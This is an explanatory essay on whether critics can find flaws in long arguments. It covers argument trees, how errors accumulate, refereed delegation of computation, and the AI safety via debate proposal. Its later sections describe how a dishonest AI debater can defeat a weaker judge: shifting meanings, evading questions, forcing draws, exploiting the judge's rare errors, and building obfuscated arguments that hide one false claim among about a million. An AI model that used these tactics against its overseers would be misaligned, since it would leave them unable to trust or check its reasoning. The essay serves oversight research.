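# Can critics reliably detect flaws in long, intricate arguments?

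## What counts as a flaw, and what it takes to find one

People ordinarily test an argument by having a critic, someone other than the arguer, look for mistakes. This works well enough for short arguments that people seldom think about it. Long arguments are harder to check. A mathematical proof can run to hundreds of pages, and often no single reader can check all of it. Philosophers, argumentation theorists, mathematicians and computer scientists have asked whether critics can still find the mistakes in such long arguments, and how much it counts in an argument's favor when critics find none. Artificial intelligence researchers have recently taken up these questions too, because AI systems now produce reasoning that people struggle to verify.

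### Arguments as trees

Suppose some friends wonder whether Ana can get to a wedding, and one of them argues that she can:

- Ana can be at the church by noon.
  - The 9:10 train runs today.
    - The printed timetable lists it.
    - The railway's website lists it.
    - A neighbour caught it last Saturday.
  - The train reaches the town at 11:15.
  - The walk from the station to the church takes half an hour.
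    - The distance on the map is two kilometres.
    - Ana walks four kilometres an hour.

This is an argument tree. The conclusion is at the top, the subclaims that support it are below, and the branches end in claims that somebody can judge directly, for instance by looking at a map.

The three subclaims directly below the conclusion form a conjunctive argument, one that fails if any of its steps fails. If the train is not running, it hardly matters how far the church is from the station. The reasons for thinking that the train runs form a cumulative argument, one that can survive the loss of some of its support. Without the neighbour, the timetable and the website still give good support. Haack, in *From the Chain to the Cable*, quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote that philosophical reasoning should be a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is "no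 stronger than its weakest link".

Argumentation theorists use a related pair of terms, "linked" and "convergent" support, which Hitchcock traces to a 1977 textbook by Stephen Thomas in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014). One of Hitchcock's examples of convergent support is a case against capital punishment: it violates human rights codes, nobody can reverse it after a wrongful conviction, it deters no better than a long prison term, and it is not needed to stop the convict from killing again. A reader who rejects the point about deterrence can still weigh the other three.

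However, linked support is not quite the same as a conjunctive argument. Hitchcock gives the example of an argument that there is no life on Mars because life would make the atmosphere unstable, the atmosphere is not unstable, and Mars is an asteroid. The last premise is false, but this doesn't weaken the argument. So a critic who has refuted a premise still has to show that the conclusion needed it. Hitchcock also thinks that for some arguments there may be no fact of the matter about which kind of support they offer. If so, an arguer whose premise has been refuted can reply that the other premises support the conclusion without it.

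The length of an argument is the number of claims in its tree, nine in Ana's case. Width is the number of subclaims directly under a claim, and depth is the number of levels below the conclusion. Arguments of the same length can differ in width and depth. A hundred claims might form a single chain, each resting on the next, or ninety-nine of them might sit directly under one conclusion. A tree with three subclaims under every claim has 59,049 claims ten levels below the conclusion, but a reader who follows one branch down to that level passes only ten subclaims.

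An argument is sensitive if a small error in its subclaims can overturn its conclusion. Ana has 15 minutes to spare, so if the church is actually two and a half kilometres away, she still arrives in time, at about 11:53. If she had needed to be there by 11:45, the same error would have made her late. The first version is stable against an error of that size and the second is sensitive to it, although their trees have the same shape.

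### Kinds of flaw

A flaw is a false premise, an invalid step, a shift of meaning or a missing step that leaves the conclusion unsupported. If the map is wrong and the church is five kilometres off, the argument has a false premise. If today is Sunday and the only evidence for the train is that it ran on a Saturday, the premise is true but the step from it is invalid. If the town has two stations, and the train stops at one while the friend measured the walk from the other, the meaning of "the station" shifts. The tree above already has a missing step, because nothing in it establishes that Ana can get to the 9:10.

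These flaws require different things from a critic. To spot a false premise about the distance to the church, a critic has to know the town, because rereading the argument won't expose it. A critic can find an invalid step from the text alone. A shift of meaning is also in the text, but finding it requires comparing two places, which may be far apart in a long argument. Since each claim is true in its own sense, a critic who checks claims one at a time can pass every one of them and miss the shift.

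Missing steps are also hard to judge, because every written argument leaves something out, and how much it may leave out depends on the reader. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems write and check proofs, includes the case of a checker that rejected a valid proof, which experts had accepted, because it used a standard approximation without rederiving it. But *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allows critics to object to an answer for obscurity alone, when so much is missing or unexplained that nobody could check it with reasonable effort.

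Plenty of errors are not flaws in this sense. Greiffenhagen observes that mistakes in the mathematical literature run from simple typos to problems that invalidate the proof. The apparent size of an error is a poor guide to the damage it does. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors of three grades of severity in real scientific papers, and classed a wrong sign on a minor term as subtle. Elsewhere in an argument, a wrong sign can be fatal. Three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

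### Four tasks for a critic

"Finding the flaw" covers at least four separate achievements: knowing that something is wrong, locating it, demonstrating it, and getting a judge to accept the demonstration.

Knowing that something is wrong is often the easiest part of finding a flaw, because the evidence can come from outside the argument. If the steps are valid and the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. The classic example is the ontological argument, which tries to establish the existence of God by reason alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* reports Bertrand Russell's remark that it is much easier to be persuaded that such arguments fail than to say what is wrong with them.

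Locating a flaw means naming the step that is wrong, which can sometimes be done by elimination. A Notre Dame philosophy handout, *Anselm's ontological argument*, describes a mathematician whose computer program supposedly guarantees victory in every game of chess. That assumption, together with two others, leads validly to a false conclusion. Because there are only three assumptions and the other two are uncontroversial, the one about the program must be false. But if an argument has three thousand steps, all about equally plausible, knowing that one of them is false gives hardly any reason to doubt a particular one. An argument is called obfuscated when its conclusion is known to be false but neither side can locate the flaw with a feasible amount of work.

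To demonstrate a flaw, a critic has to produce something that other people can check. Marro and colleagues base their whole method on this requirement. They ask AI systems to criticise one another's answers to mathematical questions, and each objection must come with a "witness", an object that certifies the error and that a judge can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. A witness could be a counterexample to a lemma or a line of algebra that does not follow. They argue that a reader may be unable to certify a fifty-page proof but still able to check whether a given line follows from the one before. They concede that some subjects, such as subjective evaluation, do not supply such witnesses.

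The judge is the person or system that decides between arguer and critic, and may know less than either. In the scheme of Marro and colleagues, the judge has a limited budget and may uphold an objection, reject it or leave it unresolved. The scheme requires that the judge never uphold a bad witness, but an actual judge may reject a correct objection or accept a wrong one. An objection upheld by an ideal judge shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer with no upheld objection may still contain a flaw that these critics didn't establish within this budget.

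### Refuting an argument without refuting its conclusion

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that regions sharing a border differ. The hard part was to colour a region whose neighbours already used all four colours. Kempe freed a colour by swapping two colours, such as red and yellow, throughout a chain of connected regions. One case needed two such swaps. Either swap alone keeps neighbouring regions different colours, but in 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map on which doing both gives two neighbouring regions the same colour.

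Mathematicians had accepted Kempe's proof for eleven years. Heawood's map showed exactly where it failed, and anyone with coloured pencils could confirm the flaw by following the swaps. The map did not show that some map needs five colours. None does, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken established in 1976 when they gave the first correct proof of the four colour theorem, partly using Kempe's chains. Heawood also used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough.

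It is easy to confuse the two kinds of refutation. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport had said in talks that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. He apologised in a 2019 correction, *Errors in Proofs*, and wrote that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. The difference may be large. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggests, on what it admits is anecdotal evidence, that flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than proofs of false ones. If that is right, critics of mathematics usually lack the easiest warning of a flaw, a counterexample to the conclusion. Kempe's conclusion was true, so no counterexample could have sent people back to look for the mistake.

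### Detection and false alarms

Describing a critic's reliability requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of flaws that the critic finds. The false alarm rate is the share of sound arguments or steps that the critic calls flawed.

In an argument of 100 steps, two of them flawed, a critic who objects to every step finds both flaws, for a detection rate of 100%. But that critic also objects to all 98 sound steps, for a false alarm rate of 100%, so the objections don't show which steps are flawed. A critic who never objects has a false alarm rate of 0% but is equally useless, because both flaws go undetected.

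Real checkers can lean well towards the first extreme. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers used in training AI systems, reports figures for AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers. On test sets whose wrong answers were deliberate corruptions, it caught 98.0% of the wrong answers but also rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

Published figures need some care because papers define "false positive" differently. In that survey, it means a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Zubeldia and colleagues use it to mean a mistaken objection, and they calculate the rate as a share of all objections. Their reviewing system found 70.6% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, and 2.8% of the objections it raised against the unaltered papers were clearly false. The 2.8% doesn't measure the share of sound steps that drew an objection.

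In a long argument, a critic can catch every flaw and still be wrong in most of its objections. Suppose one of a thousand steps is flawed, and a critic always detects flaws but also objects to 1% of sound steps. It will raise about eleven objections, and ten of them will be mistaken.

Measuring false alarms also requires knowing which arguments are sound. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), AI checkers rejected some proofs that human annotators had marked correct. Most of the stronger checkers' apparent false alarms pointed to critical errors that the annotators had missed.

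### How small errors accumulate

If each step of an argument has a probability ε of being flawed, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps are sound is

(1 − ε)^n

If each step of an argument independently has probability ε of being wrong, all n steps are sound with probability (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 1% and n = 100, that is about 37%. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) trace the worry that errors accumulate back to David Hume and give an example with a lower error rate. Even at one error in a thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Similarly, a critic who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently, has only about a 37% chance of raising no objections to a wholly sound argument of 100 steps.

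Independence means that a flaw at one step doesn't change the chance of a flaw at any other. This is a strong assumption, because an arguer who misunderstands a concept will probably misuse it repeatedly, so flaws cluster in some arguments and leave others clean. In the extreme case, one arguer in 100 gets every step wrong and the rest get none wrong. The error rate per step is still 1%, but a given argument has a 99% chance of being entirely sound. If instead every argument had 100 steps and exactly one flaw, the error rate per step would still be 1%, but no argument would be entirely sound.

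The formula also assumes that an argument fails if any step does. Viteri and DeDeo point out that a proof may reach the same point by two independent lines of reasoning, in which case it fails only if both lines do. For two lines of k steps each, the chance of failure is (1 − (1 − ε)^k)², compared with 1 − (1 − ε)^(2k) for a single chain of the same total length. At ε = 1% and k = 50, the two lines have about a 16% chance of failure and the single chain about 63%.

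People disagree about whether length alone is a reason to doubt an argument. But a long argument that depends on every step may well contain a flaw if the steps are less than extremely reliable, and there are three main views about whether critics can be expected to find it. One is that critics can deal with arguments of any length because they need to find only one flaw. Another is that even expert critics can miss the flaws in a long argument. The third is that the arguer must present the argument in a form that others can check.

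## The view that one flaw is enough, so criticism can handle any length

People who think criticism can cope with arguments of any length point out that in a conjunctive argument of a hundred steps, the arguer has to get every step right, while a critic has to find only one that is wrong. On their view, length favours the critic, because each extra step is another one that the arguer could get wrong and the critic could attack.

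### From counterexamples to flaws

No number of observed white swans can prove that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan disproves it. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the first chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper traces this asymmetry to the logical form of universal statements, which particular observations can contradict but never imply.

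Likewise, a false conclusion reached by valid steps shows that some premise is false, but not which one. *Karl Popper on logic of falsification* (Matt, 2010) reprints a passage from the same book that makes this point about scientific theories, that a failed prediction refutes the whole set of assumptions behind it without showing which one is false.

Popper also admits that a theory's defenders can always escape refutation, for example by adding an assumption or changing a definition after a counterexample appears. He proposes rules of method that forbid such escapes. Anyone who wants to extend his asymmetry to long arguments therefore needs a way to locate the faulty step, and rules that stop the arguer from changing the argument during the search.

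### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game meant to provide both, so that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In this zero-sum game, two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

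"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover the beaches, the season and every other destination, but the debate follows only one line of objection and reply.

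Suppose an arguer builds an argument tree, supporting a conclusion with q subclaims, each of those with q more, and so on for d levels. Checking the whole argument would require judging q^d claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the critic picks one of the first q subclaims and says it is false, and both sides drop the others. The arguer defends that subclaim with q more, the critic picks one of those, and after d rounds they reach a claim that the judge can check directly. With q = 10 and d = 6, the debate takes six rounds, while a full check would cover a million claims.

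The result can settle the whole argument because if a claim is false and would follow from its subclaims, at least one subclaim is false. A critic who knows which one picks it, and the arguer then has to defend it. This repeats until the arguer is defending a false claim that the judge can check. If the conclusion is true and the arguer has supported it with true subclaims throughout, every branch the critic can take ends at a true claim. The critic can also object that the subclaims would not support the claim even if they were true, so the judge has to be able to check that step too.

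A single path is good evidence about the tree only if a capable opponent chose it. If one of the million claims at the bottom is false and the critic picks branches at random, the debate will almost certainly never reach it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) follows one dispute to its end. An AI system has written a pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program), and a second system reviews it. The changes are long and complicated, and the judge has not studied them.

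1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function through on that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step, which calls a function from a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library function doesn't do what the coder says.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
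5. The reviewer replies that the system on which the program will run has a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

The judge can now look up which version is installed, which takes a moment and requires no understanding of the pull request. If the reviewer is wrong, the code could still have bugs elsewhere. But the reviewer could have attacked any part of the code and chose this one, so a loss here suggests that a good reviewer had no stronger objection.

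### Long chains and shifting arguers

A chain of a thousand steps looks harder to shorten than a broad tree, because each step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues propose that the arguer state what the first half of the chain establishes. If the conclusion is wrong, either that intermediate result is wrong or the second half contains an error. The critic picks a half, the arguer states what holds at its midpoint, and they repeat the process. Ten rounds reduce a thousand steps to one.

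Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a mathematical proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may not know many of the words in it but can still see whether its form is valid, just as anyone can see that if all blickets are wugs and this is a blicket, then this is a wug. Because Alice said that Lemma 23.8 was the *first* mistake, she has accepted everything before it and can't retreat to an earlier line each time she loses a point. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical.

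A small experiment in the same paper suggests how much it matters to hold debaters to their claims. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit. One argued for the right digit and the other, the liar, argued for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal to a third program, the judge, which saw nothing else. They could not misreport the pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to name a digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. When the liar could change digits during the game, this fell to 74.4%. The judge was an image classifier, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would judge an argument in words.

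The rule that one flaw is enough fits conjunctive arguments better than cumulative ones, which can survive the loss of some support. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state their confidence in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only for being overstated. They think experiments are needed before anyone can trust such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

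### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues also asked how hard a question a debate could settle if both sides played perfectly. They answered with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as the square or the cube. Trying all 2^n settings of n switches takes much longer than that when n is large. In the theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm H replaces the human judge. H reads the question q and the debaters' statements and answers yes or no.

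On its own, H can settle only the problems it can solve itself, which make up the class P. If one adviser may supply a hint x, H can also confirm any "yes" that has a checkable hint:

∃x H(q, x)

This means that there is some x for which H answers yes. Problems of this form make up the class NP. A jigsaw puzzle is an informal example, because a finished jigsaw proves that the pieces fit together, however long it took to assemble. But a hint of this kind can't easily show that *no* arrangement works. For that it helps to have an opponent:

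∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Now suppose the statement is that, for some x, H answers yes whatever y is. In the corresponding short debate, Alice chooses x, and then Bob, who wants H to answer no, chooses y. Alice can always win if the statement is true, and Bob has a winning reply to any x if it is false.

In longer debates, the debaters alternate more often. Suppose Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y and Alice chooses z, each of them either true or false. Alice wins if at least one of x and y is true and z differs from y. She can always win by making x true and then making z the opposite of y. If the rules also require z to equal x, Bob can always win by giving y the same value as x. To judge one game, a judge only has to look at three values. With a hundred variables there are 2^100 possible games, but the judge looks at only a hundred values.

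If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the perfect move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

Such a short debate can settle such a long computation because each round halves the part in dispute. Suppose Alice claims that a computer with m bits of memory, counting everything that determines its next step, will eventually print "yes". Those bits have only 2^m arrangements, and a computer that returns to an earlier arrangement will repeat itself forever, so if it ever finishes, it must finish within 2^m steps. Alice writes down what the memory contains halfway through. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice gives the midpoint of that half, and after about m rounds they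 disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Each round has the form of the quantifiers above, because Alice claims there is a midpoint such that, for either half, the claim holds.

Counting prime numbers works the same way. There are 78,498 primes below a million. If Alice says there are 78,499, she also has to say how many lie below 500,000. If she correctly says 41,538, she is committed to 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many, so Bob picks that half. After about twenty halvings, she is claiming that a particular number is prime when it isn't. The judge only has to test that number and do some addition and subtraction along the way. Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies, since they don't expect any trainable system to solve every problem in PSPACE.

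### How much the judge has to read

Even a polynomial-time judge might have to read a very long debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) works out how much of it the judge can skip. The paper defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must read to be sure of the right answer when the honest side plays perfectly.

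Their basic method applies to circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the answer to a question, and Alice maintains that the answer is 0. She writes down the output of every gate. If the answer is really 1, then either her own final gate shows a 1 or some gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs. Bob names the gate. The judge reads its number, which takes log s bits (with logarithms to base 2), and then reads three more bits, the gate's output and its two inputs. So the judge reads at most

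log s + 3

bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23. The debaters save nothing, because Alice writes out a million values and Bob has to find the bad one among them.

The same method can reduce the judge's work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob either accepts it or points to one faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for every problem in PSPACE the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, where n is the length of the question. They also prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE in which the computer also gets extra information of polynomial length, the same for all questions of a given length.

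A judge can't do much better than this. If every bit of the question can affect the answer, the judge must be able to look at any of them. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different places, so ℓ must be at least log n, which is about 20 for a question of a million bits. That is a minimum, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues give 20 as roughly the number of bits a judge would need for such a question, however complex it is. If the judge's calculation takes n² gates, their formula gives 43, which is still tiny compared with a million.

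Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved an earlier result of this kind in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*. They showed that a judge who tosses O(log n) coins to decide where to look needs to read only a fixed number of bits of the debate, and that such debates can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. They count only bits read from the debate, whereas the 2026 figure also includes any bits of the question that the judge reads.

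### Disputes about long calculations

Computer scientists have built working systems on the same principle. Suppose a company can't run a trillion-step program itself, so it pays two cloud providers to run it and gets two different answers. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), by Canetti and colleagues, offers a way to find out which provider is wrong.

Both providers started from the same state (the contents of the computer's memory) and finished in different ones, so there must be a first step where they differ. A referee asks each of them for the state halfway through. If the states match, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Forty halvings narrow a trillion steps to one, which the referee carries out to see who got it wrong. Each time, the providers send only a hash of their memory, a short fingerprint that they can't feasibly match with different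 contents later. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), which uses the same search, each side also keeps a copy of the last agreed state so that it doesn't have to start again from the beginning after every halving.

This is probably the best case for the view that criticism works at any length. The honest provider only has to run the program and report its own results. Comparing these with the other provider's results locates the flaw, so the honest provider doesn't need to work out where the other went wrong. One honest provider among many is enough, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* describes a prototype called Quin that did this for ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), such protocols are also simpler and much more efficient than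 those that have to get a guarantee from a single untrusted party.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural network training. Its referee finds the first training step where two providers' results differ, and then the single operation within that step where they diverge, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the network. By comparison, a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as running the program.

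However, this only works if each step has exactly one right result. Computers round off fractions, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Two kinds of hardware may add in different orders, so two honest providers could disagree right away. Arun and colleagues had to write software that fixes the order of operations, and it slowed one small language model by about 60%. They also note that if every provider is dishonest, the referee will still expose all but one and then accept the last one's wrong answer.

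Randomness is a more serious problem. Irving and colleagues consider a simulation in which every step includes some random noise. A dishonest debater could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable. A critic who searches for a bad step won't find one, because the flaw shows only when the steps are taken together. Irving and colleagues found no natural form of debate that handles this.

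### What the case assumes

The theorems about debate put no limit on the debaters' computing power. If Alice miscounts the primes in a range and gives a separate count for each half, Bob has to know the right counts to tell which half is wrong, and for a large enough range nobody can calculate them. In their paper on obfuscation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong, because a dishonest arguer could split a false claim into parts so hard that a critic with ordinary computing power can't tell which is false. Refereed computation requires much less computing power, because both parties only need to be able to run the program.

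The judge must also judge the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion, and that a judge may lose track of a hundred statements even if each is easy to check. They leave the question of how well real judges do to experiments.

Scientists face the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that every test of a theory must stop at some simple statement of observation, which scientists decide to accept. He compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which settles the matter for practical purposes but may be mistaken, and which a court can later overturn.

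Debaters can exploit a judge's rare mistakes because they choose which claim the judge decides. This can offset the advantage of deciding only one claim at the end of a debate, rather than checking every claim in a long argument and having many chances to err. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of directly checkable claims, and a sound argument has a million of them at the bottom of its tree. The judge would wrongly reject about ten thousand, and a dishonest critic who knows the judge well enough has to steer the debate to only one of them.

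## The view that a long argument can hide its flaw from everyone

The theorems about debate assume a critic who can always tell which subclaim is false. People who hold this view think that in a long argument even an expert often can't tell. Much of the case for it comes from experiments at the AI company OpenAI, where researchers had people play the debate game against each other.

### Debates about physics

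Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the first experiments, from the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Most of the problems came from a book called *Thinking Physics*, and they were short but tricky. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and then melts into that much water.)

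Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, so they aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. At first the debates fell short of this target even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or draw attention away from the weak part of the argument.

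So they gave the debates a structure. In each round, both debaters supported their answers with a few short claims and objected to each other's claims. The next round was about one of the disputed claims, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This made questions harder to evade but made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a debater had only 250 characters to make an argument.

In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't mean any water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, a larger displacement would make water spill, but the displacement doesn't change. When either claim was attacked, the debater could use the meaning that made it true.

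Cross-examination was the remedy for this. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy hasn't seen which claim is now under attack, so it can't choose a meaning that avoids the attack. If its answers are consistent, the critic attacks the claim that is false on that reading, and if they vary, the critic shows the judge the contradiction. This is easy to do with an AI system, and with people, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement can answer instead. Barnes and colleagues also report a proof that cross-examination extends what perfect debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose checkable hints are exponentially long.

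Another fault was that a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached a point the judge could decide. *Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, says the solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next point. Debaters who know of a real flaw make up for the deduction by winning, but those who keep attacking a sound argument only lose points.

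They made several smaller changes as well:

- Some arguments consisted of true claims that together gave a false impression. Debaters could now choose to argue about whether the claims supported the answer, instead of about one of the claims.
- If the debater with the better guess wins, someone who says 99.99% will beat someone who correctly says 98% in 98% of cases. A new scoring rule rewarded accurate probabilities instead.
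- Some judges were inattentive. New judges had to answer five out of five questions on critical reasoning correctly, and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

### The problem that no rule cured

In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes believed that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go farther. Barnes was pretty sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

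The honest side could still have offered the judge the argument about perpetual motion. But the judge would then have had to decide which of two whole arguments was stronger, and debate was meant to replace that decision with a much smaller one.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their case can be put as follows:

1. For many questions, a dishonest debater can make a long argument for a wrong answer in which only a few steps are flawed and neither side knows which.
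2. The argument is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
3. Some right answers also need long arguments that a few flaws would ruin. A dishonest critic can say that such an argument has a flaw somewhere, without being able to say where.
4. The honest debater can't convince the judge that a critic would have found a flaw in the sound argument if there had been one.
5. Therefore, the judge can't tell which of these long arguments to accept.

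If the judge accepts every long argument in which nobody can locate a flaw, dishonest arguers will win with obfuscated arguments, but if the judge rejects them all, dishonest critics will defeat sound arguments just by saying there must be a mistake. Calling it a draw doesn't help much either, because a procedure that usually ends in draws can't settle questions, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

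Irving and colleagues already knew that the best strategy in a debate might require more computation than the debaters could manage. Barnes and Christiano added the claim that people can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, and that the result looks like honest argument. The first and fourth premises are therefore the most disputed.

### Factoring a large number

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, which were chosen to be extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

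The honest debater says that RSA-2048 isn't prime, and cites a kind of test that can show this without finding the number's factors. For example, if an odd number n is prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 9, 2^8 is 256, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 9 isn't prime. The honest debater runs a test of this sort on RSA-2048 and proves that the test never identifies a prime number as non-prime.

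The dishonest debater says there are no such factors, picks a number X, and argues:

1. There is no prime factor below X.
2. There is no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Both claims have to be limited to factors up to the square root of RSA-2048, because otherwise the larger factor, which lies above the square root, would let the debater identify a false claim whatever X was. If the honest debater could always pick the false claim, each choice would halve the range in which the smaller factor might lie, and after about a thousand choices only that factor would be left. So a critic who could reliably locate the flaw could also factor the number.

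The arguer doesn't need to know the factors either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the arguer divides the possible factors into many intervals and claims that each contains no factor. This takes the arguer hardly any work, but the critic has to search the intervals one by one. If there are a million intervals and at most two contain a factor, a critic who picks one at random has at most a two in a million chance of finding a false claim.

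Suppose the dishonest debater responds in the same way, claiming that the proof of the test must contain a mistake that is too hard to find. The judge then hears from each debater that some step in the other's argument must be wrong but nobody can say which. Checking a few steps doesn't help, because every step of the honest argument and almost every step of the dishonest one is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The proof that the test works is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The honest debater could explain this to the judge, who could then treat the failure to find a mistake as good evidence for the proof but not for the claims about factors. The judge could also refuse to accept arguments that depend on a problem known to be hard. The fourth premise is therefore false in this case.

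### Making the flaw hard to find

A more general method uses statements that are as uncertain as a coin toss. Suppose that F is false and the arguer wants to defend it. The arguer picks a statement A that both sides think is 50% likely to be true, and claims:

1. A
2. If A, then F

These two claims imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second. The arguer can then defend the first claim by picking another such statement, B, and claiming:

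1. If B, then A
2. If (if B, then A), then A

In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, both of these claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. The arguer can defend "if A, then F" the same way with a third statement, C. There are now four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further level doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false, so after twenty levels there is one false claim among about a million.

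A judge would probably be suspicious of this argument, since A need not have anything to do with F. For physics, Barnes and Christiano therefore recommend subclaims that an honest debater could plausibly make. A good subclaim is probably true if the arguer's answer is right, about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and substantial enough to support the answer. An arguer who makes many such subclaims will end up either defending something true or having plenty of false assumptions that make the wrong answer easy to defend.

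Barnes and Christiano published arguments of this kind about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws except to check every claim. For comparison, they also published parts of some honest arguments. These had twenty or thirty claims even though much of each argument tree was missing, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater about a claim at the bottom of the tree, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

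Honest debaters have to give arguments that differ from their own reasoning. If they solved the problem partly by intuition, they have to justify the intuition to the judge or replace it with a longer argument that does without it. So an argument isn't necessarily obfuscated just because nobody would have reached the conclusion that way.

### Small arguments and robust arguments

If critics don't know where to look, the best they can do is search at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if such a search would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. This holds if the argument is small enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only when many of its steps are.

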